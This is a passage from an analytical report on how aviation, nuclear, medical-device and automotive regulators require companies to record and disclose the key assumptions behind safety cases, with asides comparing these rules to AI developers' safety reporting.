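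Boeing also made a version of the Nimrod mistake. Its engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because an earlier version already flew on a military tanker, and they reused parts of the safety analysis for the previous 737 without enough checking. The tanker's MCAS had at least two sensors, could act only once per activation and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the column. The MAX's version had none of these protections, so the tanker's record was little evidence of its safety.

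## Nuclear plants: what a regulator relies on must be on the record

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, may read a company's files, but they may not base a licensing decision on anything in them until the company has formally submitted it. This rule should make it harder to approve a design from a summary while the assumptions stay in the company's files, as the FAA did with MCAS.

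### The docket and the audit

The docket is the NRC's formal record on a plant. A company that wants a licence, or a change to one, files its application there, and anyone can read most of it online. The company keeps far more than it files, including detailed calculations, procedures and computer codes. NRC staff can examine this material in a regulatory audit, at the company's offices or through a web portal.

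Under the NRC's office instruction LIC-111, *Regulatory Audits* (2019), staff conduct audits to understand the application, verify information, and identify what the company still has to submit. Whatever the staff rely on for a finding "must be submitted on the docket". They may not base a licensing decision solely on an audit or put final conclusions in the audit summary.

Before an audit, the staff write a plan and publish it with any sensitive details removed. Afterwards they have 90 days to write a summary, or less if the decision is due sooner. The summary lists the documents they read in enough detail for someone else to find the same versions. Illinois's new AI law requires auditors to describe only the nature of the information they reviewed.

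The portal must stop NRC staff from downloading or copying anything, because NRC doesn't want a company's working papers to become official records that the agency would have to keep. Any document in an employee's possession can also fall within a freedom of information request. So the agency often has no copy of what its staff read, and the list of documents is useful only if the company has kept the documents themselves.

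The rule's weakest point is that staff have to judge for themselves when reading a document for understanding has become relying on it. An engineer who opens a calculation, finds it reassuring and moves on may never ask the company to submit it, and the public then cannot see why the engineer stopped worrying. A busy reviewer has some reason to decide that this kind of reading was not reliance.

### Key assumptions go in the application

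The NRC specifies in advance which assumptions a company must submit from a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of how accidents could unfold at a plant and how often each might happen. Regulatory Guide 1.200 divides the model's documentation into "archival" documents, which the company keeps available for audit, and "submittal" documents, which go in with the application. Most details of the model are archival. The key assumptions belong in the submittal, along with the peer reviewers' (outside specialists who check the model) assessments of them.

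The guide calls an assumption "key" if it could influence the decision. This is the closest of the rules compared so far to sorting assumptions by how much depends on them. *License Amendment Request for Adoption of TSTF-505, Revision 1*, a standard application for one common type of licence change, has a separate enclosure for key assumptions and sources of uncertainty.

The guide also saves work, because NRC (2020) explained that its reviewers would no longer need to examine the whole model in depth and could concentrate on the key assumptions and whatever the peer reviewers had flagged. This makes the company's list more important, because an assumption that neither the company nor the peer reviewers pick out may get no attention.

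A company may not have to test how much a key assumption matters if the assumption follows a "consensus" method, one that the NRC has already accepted for that purpose. This exception is sensible for methods backed by good evidence, but it can also exempt an unchecked convention like the four-second response time Boeing used.

### An audit at Shearon Harris

In October 2019 Duke Energy asked to change the rules for repairs at Shearon Harris, its nuclear plant in North Carolina. An American plant normally has a fixed time to repair a piece of safety equipment before it must take further action, such as shutting down. Duke wanted to calculate the time from its risk models instead. Under the industry guidance for these calculations, NEI 06-09, the plant can keep running until the extra chance of core damage built up during the repair reaches 1 in 100,000, with a maximum of 30 days. (There is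 a similar limit for large releases of radioactivity.) If the fault adds a risk of r per year, the time allowed, in years, is

T = 0.00001 / r

Suppose the model estimates that a broken pump adds 0.0002 per year. The plant may then run with the broken pump for 0.05 years, or about 18 days. If a bad assumption made that estimate too low and the true figure is 0.0004, the limit should be about 9 days, and the plant could run for 9 days too long. An assumption deep inside the model therefore helps determine how long a reactor operates with broken equipment.

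*Shearon Harris* (Hood, 2020) contains the plan sent to Duke for an audit from 22 to 26 June. The regulator's staff asked to see the plant's "uncertainty notebooks", which record the assumptions in its risk models, and Duke's explanation of how it had chosen the key ones. They also sent 30 questions, including one about accumulators, tanks that use nitrogen gas to push water into the reactor's cooling system in an accident. If operators don't close the tanks off in time, the nitrogen can follow the water in. Duke's model didn't count on operators closing them, and apparently didn't include the effects of the nitrogen either. This gap had remained through several earlier public documents.

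| Date | Document | What it recorded about the tanks |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Duke's answer to an NRC request for additional information, on an earlier application | Duke would update its models to account for closing off the tanks |
| September 2019 | The NRC's safety evaluation, which explains its decision on that application | The update was one of four changes to the models still to be made |
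| October 2019 | Duke's application on repair times | The gap appeared among the key assumptions, with a promise to add the operators' action before using the new times |
| May 2020 | The NRC's audit plan | The staff asked whether Duke had made the update, and whether it would also cover what happens if operators fail to act |

The gap was in a model that Duke did not have to file. It reached the docket through a formal request for additional information, which NRC can require an applicant to answer. When NRC approved the earlier application, it used Duke's answer to list the unfinished work in its safety evaluation. Eight months later, different questions about repair times led the staff back to the same gap, and they noticed that Duke's promised correction might cover only half of it. The corrected model might include the operators' action but still leave out the harm from failing to take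 it, in which case the correction would achieve little.

The docket also helped the staff find an assumption that was missing from the application. American plants keep portable pumps and generators, known as FLEX equipment, which the industry bought after the Fukushima accident. Duke did not mention in its application whether its risk models relied on this equipment. But the staff had read another application, in which Duke disclosed that it had updated one of the models in 2017 to do so. As Hood explained, nobody had a good method for estimating how often people would fail at some of the tasks involved, such as clearing debris and laying hoses, so assumptions about FLEX could well be key. An outsider could have spotted the omission in the same way, because both applications were on the docket.

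The NRC also questioned the assumption in Duke's flooding model that failing to stop a flood would not make operators more likely to fail at later tasks, because hours would pass in between. Reviewers had recommended checking each combination of tasks, which Duke called "a documentation issue only". The NRC staff asked for a detailed justification, and they were right to do so. Suppose operators fail at each of two tasks 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, they fail at both 1 time in 10,000. If a crew that has failed at the first task then fails at the second half the time, they fail at both 1 time in 200, which is 50 times as often.

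The NRC sent Duke an audit summary, *Shearon Harris Nuclear Power Plant, Unit 1*. Under the audit plan, if the staff found information they needed for their decision, they had to formally request it from Duke, and Duke's answer would become part of the record.

### Trade secrets

Federal rules let companies keep trade secrets out of the public docket. Under 10 CFR 2.390 (eCFR, *Public inspections, exemptions, requests for withholding*), final NRC records and correspondence about licences are public by default. A company that wants to withhold commercial information must ask when it submits the document, mark each page concerned, and give the reason beside the passage. It must also supply an affidavit, signed by an officer or senior manager, stating specifically what harm publication would cause.

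The NRC then decides whether the information is confidential by considering whether the company has kept it secret, whether companies normally do so, and whether it is already available elsewhere. If it is confidential, the NRC must still weigh the company's competitive position against the public's right to be "fully apprised" of the basis for the decision. A trade secret can therefore become public if the case depends on it.

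The NRC's test for withholding information is much harder to meet than the one AI developers face. A named manager has to swear that disclosure would cause harm, and an official can refuse the request. Anthropic judges its own redactions, and California makes developers explain theirs but doesn't require an official to approve them.

Companies usually file a sensitive report in two versions, a proprietary one and a non-proprietary one for the public. Westinghouse did this in October 2025 with a report on its reactor instruments, according to NRC's *Audit Plan for the Regulatory Audit of the Topical Report WCAP-19042-P/NP*. The public version can still be substantial. Duke Energy's redacted *Shearon Harris Nuclear Power Plant, Unit 1, Updated Final Safety Analysis Report* (2021) runs to 6,551 pages.

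A company also can't take a document back once it has become part of the basis for a decision. Otherwise it could win approval with an assumption, then withdraw the page that stated it when the assumption began to look doubtful. People with a direct interest in a case may be able to read withheld text under a protective order, so an opponent of a licence can sometimes test material the public can't see.

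Some of these details may change because President Trump's Executive Order 14300 requires the NRC to overhaul its rules. CATF's *Actions to Address Executive Order 14300* notes that the commission must now weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear energy alongside safety. Many assumptions reach the docket through requests for additional information, which take time, so faster licensing could leave fewer assumptions on the record, though it need not.

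### British limits on operation

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) puts less weight on a public record and more on a candid safety case. Its *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014) describe what inspectors should expect. Under principle SC.5, a safety case should identify where it is optimistic or uncertain and how much that matters, as well as its strengths and any claimed caution. Under AV.6, studies should test how sensitive the conclusions are to the assumptions, data and methods used. ONR's guide for inspectors, *The Purpose, Scope and Content of Safety Cases*, likewise says that a safety case should give a balanced account that does not hide weaknesses.

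An optimistic figure is one that is probably wrong in the dangerous direction. A figure can be uncertain without being optimistic, because the engineer may have chosen a cautious value for it. An author who has to list the optimistic figures can't just say that all models are uncertain. Under SC.5, Google DeepMind would have had to say how much the doubts it listed about its Gemini 2.5 Pro case mattered to the conclusion.

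Many assumptions also become rules for the people who run the plant. Condition 23 of the standard British nuclear site licence requires an operator to produce an adequate safety case and to identify in it the limits and conditions needed for safety, called operating rules. If the case assumes that the water in a cooling pond never rises above a certain temperature, that temperature can become a limit. Staff can then keep the assumption true by following the rule, without reading the safety case, and exceeding the limit breaches the licence.

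This only works for assumptions that the operator controls, such as the temperature of its own pond. For hazards it can't control, such as the height of a wave, somebody has to keep checking whether the assumption still matches what scientists know. British operators must review their safety cases periodically, usually every ten years, which may be too slow if worrying evidence appears in the second year.

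The British public sees less than the American public does. ONR can demand any part of a safety case, but operators do not normally publish all of it. Companies seeking approval for new reactor designs have published large parts of theirs, with sensitive material removed. ONR also publishes many of its own assessments, so outsiders can often read why it was satisfied, but not everything it relied on.

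### The wave at Fukushima Daiichi

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) won permission to build the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 1966 on the assumption that no tsunami there would exceed about 3.1 metres, a figure based on a wave from the 1960 Chilean earthquake. TEPCO raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002 and to 6.1 metres in 2009. The four reactors that later suffered the worst damage stood on ground 10 metres above sea level, so on any of these figures their buildings would stay dry.

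Government seismologists had cast doubt on this in 2002, when they concluded that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where the historical record showed none. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers tested this idea by taking a model of an 1896 earthquake further north and moving it south. They calculated a wave of up to 15.7 metres at the plant.

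TEPCO's managers heard the result in June 2008. In July they decided not to build defences based on it, and asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question first. TEPCO gave the figure to the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, on 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami flooded the site to a height of roughly 15 metres and knocked out nearly all the emergency power, and three reactors melted down.

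TEPCO had reasons for calling the estimate provisional. Its engineers had based it on an earthquake from another stretch of coast, and experts disagreed about whether a similar one could happen off Fukushima. The industry's standard method for calculating tsunamis did not include such an earthquake there. Rebuilding a plant after every alarming trial calculation would waste a great deal of money, and asking specialists to study the matter was not absurd. But the plant ran without extra protection during the study, and the regulator did not know the estimate that had prompted it.

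The American docket rule might not have revealed the 15.7-metre estimate. If a regulator had relied on a 5.7-metre wave, the rule would have put that assumption and its basis on the record. But the 15.7-metre estimate was evidence against the assumption, and nobody was relying on it. An audit might have uncovered it, but only if somebody had asked for recent tsunami calculations. The FAA did not receive Boeing's ten-second test result for much the same reason.

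The Japanese regulator might also have done little with it. In 2009 TEPCO had shown the agency a different provisional estimate, of nearly 9 metres, based on a tsunami in the year 869. A wave that high was well above the plant's design figure and would have swamped the seawater pumps by the shore, but the agency did not order immediate changes. In 2012 the commission that Japan's parliament appointed to investigate the accident called it "man-made", and blamed both TEPCO and the regulator's closeness to the industry. It also found that TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a wave above ground level could cut off the plant's power.

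The courts have been more divided. Tokyo judges acquitted three former TEPCO executives of professional negligence in 2019, partly because they did not consider the warning reliable enough to oblige the executives to shut the plant down. An appeal court upheld the acquittals in 2023, and the Supreme Court confirmed those of the two surviving defendants in March 2025. In a shareholder lawsuit, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives in 2022 to pay the company about 13 trillion yen, but the High Court overturned this in June 2025. The Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the state was not liable to evacuees. The majority reasoned that the actual earthquake was much larger than the one in TEPCO's calculation, and that a sea wall built to the 2008 estimate would probably not have stopped the water.

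These rulings concern punishment and compensation, and they don't settle what TEPCO should have told the regulator. Evidence too weak to justify closing a power station may still be strong enough that the regulator should be told about it. The regulator might have responded to disclosure by asking for watertight doors, or for spare generators on higher ground, rather than a sea wall. These measures would have been much cheaper and could have helped against a wave from any direction.

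### When a doubt becomes reportable

American law already requires nuclear companies to report some doubts without being asked. Under 10 CFR 50.9, a company must notify the NRC within two working days of identifying information with significant implications for public health and safety. But a company breaks this rule only if it has itself identified the information as significant, so the duty is weakest when the company has an interest in remaining unsure. A company in TEPCO's position could argue that it had not yet identified the information as significant because the specialists were still studying the matter.

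Another American rule, 10 CFR 50.46, avoids this problem for one important calculation, the peak temperature of the metal around the fuel when a reactor loses cooling water. If a company changes the model or finds an error in it, and the calculated temperature changes by more than 50 degrees Fahrenheit (about 28 degrees Celsius), the company must report this within 30 days. Smaller changes go into a yearly report and add up towards the 50 degrees, so a company can't avoid the limit by splitting a large change into small ones. The company must report both increases and decreases, even if it thinks the plant is still safe.

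A tsunami estimate is harder to treat this way, because it may be wrong altogether. But a company can allow for that with a little arithmetic. The Japanese seismologists put the chance of such an earthquake on a given stretch of the trench at about 6% in 30 years, or roughly 1 in 500 per year. Suppose TEPCO had thought them only 10% likely to be right. The yearly chance would still have been

0.1 × 0.002 = 0.0002

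or 1 in 5,000. ONR expects British plants to withstand natural hazards so severe that they occur only once in 10,000 years. The 15.7 metres was the worst result TEPCO calculated, and some earthquakes of this kind would have sent a smaller wave. If only half of them had flooded the site, the figure would have been 1 in 10,000, right at the British limit. TEPCO was not bound by that limit, and it could reasonably have disputed every number here. Still, even a reader who believed that the seismologists were probably wrong had good reason to take the estimate seriously.

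A workable reporting duty would therefore depend on the consequences if the doubt is right. A company would report new evidence against a key assumption when that evidence, after allowing for the chance that it is mistaken, could push the risk past the agreed limit. The company could explain in the same letter why it thought the estimate was wrong. Regulators would receive more false alarms and would need staff who could tell which reports mattered. TEPCO's engineers had their tsunami estimate nearly three years before the tsunami, which was enough time for someone outside the company to review it and disagree with the company's judgment.

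## Medical devices: how much is filed depends on the risk

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews thousands of medical devices a year, from thermometers to ventilators. It could not study them all as closely as American nuclear regulators, who can spend months on the assumptions behind one change at one plant. For devices that contain software, the FDA asks manufacturers to submit more documents if a failure could kill or seriously injure someone. Documents that aren't submitted stay in the manufacturer's design file, where FDA inspectors can read them, so they count as held for audit.

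### One question, two levels

The FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023), which replaced guidance from 2005, sets out the two sets of documents, called Basic and Enhanced. The 2023 guidance isn't law, and a manufacturer may satisfy the FDA in another way.

A manufacturer should submit the Enhanced level of documentation if a failure or flaw in the software could create a hazard with a probable risk of death or serious injury to the patient, the user or anyone nearby. According to Innolitics' *2023 FDA Guidance* (2023), a transcript of the FDA's text, the manufacturer should assess this risk as though it had not yet added any protections, and should consider hacking and foreseeable misuse.

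Boeing gave MCAS a mild rating because it expected pilots to correct any error. A device manufacturer can't choose the Basic documentation level on similar grounds. The FDA counts user training and alarms that prompt a user to step in as protections, and the manufacturer must choose the level as if the device had no protections.

The FDA wants Enhanced documentation for certain devices that test or process donated blood. It generally wants the same for Class III devices, the highest of three risk classes, and for products that combine a device with a drug, but a manufacturer can argue for Basic documentation in the last two cases. One of the FDA's examples is a pressure sensor implanted in the artery to the lungs, which qualifies for Basic because the danger comes from the implant and the procedure, not the software that reads the pressure.

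### What the manufacturer submits

| Document | Basic | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for choosing the level | Submitted | Submitted |
| Description of the software, its users and its patients | Submitted | Submitted |
| Risk management file: the plan, the risk assessment and a final report | Submitted | Submitted |
| Requirements, meaning what the software must do | Submitted | Submitted |
| Diagrams of the system | Submitted | Submitted |
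| Design specification, meaning how the software does it | Kept in the design file | Submitted |
| Development and maintenance practices | A summary, or a declaration that the company follows the relevant parts of an international standard | The summary and the complete plans, or a broader declaration |
| Tests | A summary of all testing, with full methods and results for the whole system | Also full methods and results for individual parts and how they work together |
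| Version history | Submitted | Submitted |
| Known faults, and why the company left them in | Submitted | Submitted |

Source code normally stays with the company at both levels. So does the traceability matrix, a table that links each requirement to its design and tests.

Aircraft manufacturers also keep most of their software records on file, and the FAA received only a summary of Boeing's hazard assessment. The FDA, by contrast, asks for the risk assessment itself, even at the Basic level. Before first evaluating the risks, the device manufacturer should also write down how much risk it will accept, which makes it harder to adjust the limit to fit the result.

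The FDA explicitly asks for assumptions about clinical workflow. If the software changes or replaces something a person used to do, the manufacturer should describe the workflow from beginning to end, including assumptions such as that a doctor will confirm a diagnosis before anyone acts on it. Manufacturers of AI devices should also explain which patients' data they used and what they did about bias.

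The FDA also suggests that manufacturers highlight the requirements that matter most to safety and effectiveness. These highlighted requirements resemble the list of key assumptions that American nuclear companies submit, although the software's requirements may not include assumptions about how people behave.

### A heart-rhythm detector at both levels

Two of the FDA's 27 examples involve irregular heart rhythms. One is an app anyone can buy that uses a light sensor to analyse the pulse and tells the user about possible atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm. It needs only Basic documentation. The other, a hospital monitor that sounds an alarm for life-threatening rhythms, needs Enhanced documentation.

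The main difference is what people do when the software stays silent. A nurse may take a monitor's silence to mean that the patient is safe. The app's manufacturer says that silence does not rule out disease and that the app does not replace ordinary diagnosis. If users still took silence to mean they were healthy and put off seeing a doctor, a missed episode could do serious harm. The Basic level therefore depends on the assumption that users will not do this, which reviewers can find in the statement of intended use.

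Suppose a company develops one rhythm detector and sells it in both forms. Its engineers assume that any heartbeat recorded much earlier than expected was caused by a loose sensor, so they make the software discard it. But atrial fibrillation also makes heartbeats come at irregular intervals, so the software may discard some of the evidence of the condition it is meant to detect.

For the app, the company submits a requirement that the software ignore false readings from a loose sensor. It keeps the design specification, which contains the rule for discarding early beats, and the detailed tests of that rule. It submits full results only for tests of the whole app. If most of the recordings in those tests came from people with mild irregularities, the app could pass, and the reviewer would have no particular reason to ask about discarded beats.

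For the hospital monitor, the company submits the design specification and the detailed tests, so a reviewer could ask how many real heartbeats the software discards. The reviewer would still have to notice the problem in a much larger submission.

If the company had recognised the rule as a hazard, it would have had to include it in both products' risk assessments. The extra Enhanced documents are therefore most useful for finding assumptions that the company did not think were dangerous.

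### The assurance case for infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers a drug or other fluid into a patient's body at a controlled rate. In *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*, guidance dated 2 December 2014, the FDA describes reports of pumps that delivered too much or too little fluid, alarms and batteries that failed, and controls that confused users. Some manufacturers had reported the cause as unknown, but later analysis traced many of these problems to the pumps' design. The most serious class of recall had become much more common since 2003.

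The FDA asked infusion pump manufacturers to submit a safety assurance case, its name for a safety case. Its guidance allows for "assumptions which require further exposition", so a manufacturer should explain an assumption that it could leave unsupported under Goal Structuring Notation (GSN).

The manufacturer should state who will use the pump and under what conditions, including any conditions its advertising suggests. The FDA treats the patient, the user and the surroundings as part of the pump system. It warns that background noise can drown out an alarm and that children or pets may damage a pump at home. Electromagnetic interference in a home can also exceed the levels used to test hospital equipment, so evidence from a hospital pump may not apply to the same pump used at home.

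Assumptions about users can change the estimated risk a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that a pump begins to overdose the patient in 1 infusion in 10,000, that its alarm catches 99% of these faults, and that nurses respond in time to 99% of the alarms. The chance of an overdose that nobody stops is

0.0001 × (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) = 0.000002

or about 1 in 500,000. If the pump gives so many false alarms that nurses respond in time to only 80% of the real ones, the chance is

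0.0001 × (1 − 0.99 × 0.8) = 0.00002

which is about ten times as high, even though the alarm detects faults just as well as before. The FDA asks manufacturers to justify relying on an alarm and to address the risks from false and missed alarms.

It also recommends a separate argument, often called a confidence case, that the list of hazards is complete. In the example from the GSN standard, the author simply assumed that the list was complete. FDA reviewers compare the manufacturer's arguments with reports about pumps already in use, so they have some chance of finding an assumption that has failed in practice.

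### How good the cases were

The FDA thought manufacturers' first assurance cases for infusion pumps had not been particularly successful, according to The Gray Sheet's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* (2010). The FDA then studied 30 submissions from April 2010 to August 2012. Its *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* reports that manufacturers took longer to answer the agency's questions but withdrew fewer submissions, and that the agency cleared more pumps. The FDA's own review time did not change significantly. Richard Chapman, who headed the branch that reviewed the pumps, said that preparing the cases was slowing submissions down, according to The Gray Sheet's *Assurance Cases Are Slowing Down Infusion Pump Submissions, Branch Chief Says*.

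The higher number of clearances may mean that the arguments improved, or only that manufacturers learned what reviewers wanted to read. It doesn't show that the pumps were safer in use. The FDA also reports better results from factory inspections, but these could be due to a programme, begun in November 2011, in which it had inspected all 20 registered manufacturers. The FDA does not seem to have published an assessment of the arguments.

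Chapman's (2015) slides, *The Role of Evidence in the Review of Infusion Pumps*, highlight the guidance's passages on explaining assumptions and showing that the evidence is sufficient. Manufacturers may still have been falling short in these areas. The FDA (2017) nevertheless kept the method, confirming that the guidance still represented its thinking. A cover note from 2023 adds that pumps should generally also have Enhanced documentation.

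### What patients and doctors can read

The FDA does not routinely publish the documents described so far. When it approves a Class III device, it publishes a Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data. For most other devices it reviews, the public gets either a shorter summary or the manufacturer's promise to supply safety information on request.

A Class III summary normally explains who the device is for, who should not use it, which patients took part in the main study and what harm they suffered. A reader can compare the patients studied with those the FDA approved the device for. If the study included few people over 75 but the approval covers them, the reader can see that the FDA is assuming the results also hold for that group. Assumptions about how quickly a nurse answers an alarm, or how long a plastic part will last, are less likely to appear in the summary.

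Doctors and patients learn some assumptions about use from the instructions instead. The FDA recommends that a pump's labelling state where people may use it, its alarm limits, and how temperature or pump height affects the flow. Someone caring for a relative at home may learn this way that the pump must not hang too high, even if no public summary mentions it.

A Medtronic insulin pump shows the limits of public information. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that the FDA's announcement described a trial of 123 patients over several months with no serious adverse events. Like the Nimrod's record, a clean trial of that size is weak evidence about rare events, and several months is too short to show much about how parts wear over years.

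In November 2019 Medtronic began an urgent recall over a problem with a ring on the pump. FDA inspectors learned that the company had logged more than 74,000 complaints about the ring since 2016 and had left more than 800 of them uninvestigated. Inspectors could already read complaint files, so a stronger right of access would not have helped, but an earlier inspection might have.

### What inspectors may read since February 2026

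A new rule on manufacturers' quality systems, the Quality Management System Regulation, took effect on 2 February 2026. Inspectors can now read a company's internal audits, audits of its suppliers and management review records. They had not previously reviewed these records, according to FDA Law Blog's *Understanding FDA's Risk-Based Inspection Model Under QMSR* (2026). They could already read the design file, which Greenlight Guru's *QMSR Resource Hub* says is now called the design and development file.

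Inspectors can therefore see more of what a company's own staff doubted. If an internal audit found that nobody had checked how nurses respond to a pump's alarms, an inspector could read that finding and ask what the company did about it.

The FDA previously did not inspect these records, so that companies would criticise themselves candidly, as Global Key Solutions' *QMSR Changes and What to Expect* explains. Staff who expect an inspector to read their audit may well write a milder one. It is too early to know how often this happens. RAPS's *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections* reports that problems with risk management were the most common finding between February and mid-April, but that does not show whether audits have become less frank.

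Some of the old policy also remains. Ropes & Gray's *A QMSR State of Mind* (2026) notes that the day after the rule took effect, the FDA's website still listed as current a guide saying the agency would not review such audit reports during routine inspections. King & Spalding's *The QMSR Goes Live and FDA Implements a New Medical Device Inspection* notes that the FDA also skips routine inspections of companies in an international audit programme, although it can still visit if it has concerns. For those companies, an auditor from the programme is more likely than an FDA inspector to be the first outsider to open the file.

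### What a submission can leave out

A manufacturer can submit every document on the FDA's list without stating the assumption that the device's safety depends on most. The FDA addressed this problem for infusion pumps. Its *Safety Assurance Case* (2014) says an assurance case requires the manufacturer "to explicitly describe how and why" the pump meets the safety requirements. The software guidance does not call for such an explanation, so the reviewer may have to piece the reasoning together from separate documents.

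In the webinar *Final Guidance* (2023), FDA officials say they looked for the minimum information they would generally need. Congress has told the agency since 1997 to use the "least burdensome" approach. The officials dropped the traceability matrix partly because it no longer fits how many developers work. They still expect to be able to trace each safety measure from the risk assessment to its test, and can ask for more if they see a problem. They also don't want a version history that lists thousands of minor edits, which would take time to read and could make an important change hard to find.

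These are good reasons to leave most code and routine records with the manufacturer, but weaker reasons to leave assumptions out of the filing. The company in the invented heart app example could have added one sentence saying that the software treats early heartbeats as sensor errors. A reviewer who knew about atrial fibrillation would probably then have asked for the design specification. Without that sentence, the FDA can still ask for the specification but has less reason to. The FDA already invites manufacturers to highlight their most critical requirements, so it could ask them to highlight their most critical assumptions in the same place.

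## Cars: assumptions that must reach whoever builds on the part

Chip makers design much of a car's electronics before anyone knows which car it will go into, so they have to pass their assumptions to another company, which may be the only one able to check them. A medical device manufacturer, by contrast, knows what its product is for and can tell the regulator what it assumes about nurses and patients.

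### Safety elements out of context

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, lets a supplier develop a part as a "safety element out of context". The supplier imagines a plausible vehicle system, works out what that system would require of the part and designs the part accordingly. The integrator, the company that builds the part into a real system, then compares that system with the imagined one. If they differ, the engineers have to change the system or the part, or explain why the difference does not affect safety.

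Many component makers strongly criticized this arrangement at first, but most have since learned to produce the extensive documentation it requires, according to Electronic Specifier's *Components taken out of context*. *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), from the certification company Intertek, distinguishes two kinds of assumption. Assumptions of use cover what the finished system will do, such as meeting time limits or providing protections elsewhere in the car. Assumptions of environment cover things such as electrical characteristics and interfaces. The supplier also writes a safety manual, which ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline* defines as a description of the constraints and the work required for integrating or using the part.

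Chip makers often disclose their assumptions more widely than the reasons for them. STMicroelectronics' *STM8AF series safety manual* contains the company's assumptions about the chip and its intended use. The company provides the evidence and reasoning in a separate evaluation report, under a confidentiality agreement.

### A chip that needs a watchdog

Suppose a microcontroller, a small computer on a single chip, controls an electric brake. If its program freezes, the brake may stop responding. Engineers guard against this with a watchdog, a timer that the program must signal regularly. If a signal does not arrive in time, the watchdog triggers a reset or an error (In Compliance Magazine, *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems*). An external watchdog sits on another chip, so it can still work when the microcontroller fails. STMicroelectronics' *Safety application guide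 for SPC56xL70xx/RPC56xL70xx family* lists an external watchdog among the functions of external devices for applications at ASIL D, the most demanding of the standard's four safety levels.

The figures in this example are invented. The chip maker assumes a brake that can tolerate a fault for 10 milliseconds before becoming dangerous. It also assumes that an external watchdog will reset the chip within 6 milliseconds of the last signal, and that the brake will need another 2 milliseconds to reach a safe state. The total is 8 milliseconds, which leaves 2 to spare.

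| Subject | Assumption in the safety manual | What the integrator checks | What the maker keeps for an assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | The watchdog resets the chip within 6 ms of the last signal | Freezes the program on purpose and measures the delay | Tests of how the chip behaves when reset |
| Brake | It tolerates a fault for 10 ms and reaches a safe state 2 ms after a reset | Measures both times on the real brake | The reasoning behind the two figures |
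| Independence | The watchdog has its own power supply and clock | Looks for shared parts in the circuit | The analysis of faults that could disable both chips |
| Lifetime | 12,000 hours of operation over 20 years | Compares this with how the vehicle will be used | Ageing tests and failure-rate calculations |

An integrator who fits a slower, 20-millisecond watchdog will leave the brake without control for up to 22 milliseconds. Even if the integrator fits the watchdog in the manual and it works as the chip maker assumed, a safe state after 8 milliseconds comes too late if the real brake tolerates a fault for only 7. The integrator therefore has to check that the car meets the chip maker's assumption and that the assumption is right for its brake.

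The test with the frozen program can reveal a third mistake. A programmer may have put the code that signals the watchdog in a routine that keeps running after the main program has stopped. The watchdog then receives its signal on time and never resets the chip. An engineer could not find this mistake by reading the circuit diagram and the watchdog's data sheet.

The integrator can't do its job without the figures in the manual, and none of them would help a competitor much. The maker has a better reason to restrict the failure analysis, which describes the chip's design in detail.

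### Who is at fault if nobody checks

Microchip says in *Abbreviations and Definitions*, part of a chip safety manual, that all assumptions of use "shall be verified and fulfilled by the System Integrator". Under this rule, an integrator who received the 6-millisecond condition and ignored it is at fault.

A chip maker can't settle legal liability with a sentence in a manual, though. An injured person can often claim against the carmaker, whichever company made the mistake, and the companies then argue about their contracts. European product liability law gives a component maker a defence if the defect comes from the design of the product containing the component. That defence would be much weaker if the manual had asked only for "a suitable watchdog", or if the maker had later corrected the 6-millisecond figure without telling existing customers.

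There may also be several integrators in a row. The chip maker sells to a brake supplier, which sells to a carmaker, which may sell cars to a taxi company. The brake supplier can check the watchdog, but it may not know how many hours a day the car will run, so it has to pass the lifetime assumption on. A private car driven 600 hours a year would take 20 years to reach the 12,000-hour limit, while a robotaxi that runs 16 hours a day would reach it in 750 days. If the brake supplier treats the chip's manual as an internal working paper, the taxi company may never learn of the limit.

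### UL 4600 and measurements from the road

Removing the driver can also make a part's safety level too low. ISO 26262 bases the level on how badly a failure could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and whether the people involved could avoid the harm. For a failure that could kill someone in everyday driving, the level is B if at least 99% of drivers could be expected to cope, but D if fewer than 90% could. A part built to level B on the assumption of an alert driver may therefore fall two levels short in a car without one. Boeing's rating of MCAS similarly relied on pilots being able to cope with a failure.

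UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation UL. It requires the developer to write a safety case, record its assumptions and have it independently assessed. The developer must also choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to claims in the case. Each indicator has a threshold, and crossing it is evidence that a claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt.

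Suppose a developer claims that its car will fail to notice a pedestrian in time in only 1 encounter in 1,000,000. The camera misses 1 in 1,000, the lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) misses 1 in 1,000, and the developer assumes that the two fail independently:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

After a million encounters, the camera has missed about 1,000 people. If the assumption is right, the lidar should have missed about one of them too. The developer can count these double misses from recordings, because the car usually detects the person a moment later. If the developer finds 20, the true rate of double misses is about 1 in 50,000, which is 20 times the rate in the safety case. A sensible threshold might be 5, since more than 5 would occur only about 1 time in 1,700 if the assumption were true.

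Measuring each sensor separately would not have exposed the problem, because each still misses 1 in 1,000. The indicator has to test the assumption about how their misses are related. Waiting for deaths would be worse and far slower, since the United States has only a little over one death per 100 million miles driven.

Choosing good indicators is difficult. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises a European Commission paper from October that tested several on recordings containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, which means it would rank a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. The time left before a collision at current speeds scored 0.832. These results are encouraging, but the recordings are of human drivers,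 and automated cars may crash in different ways.

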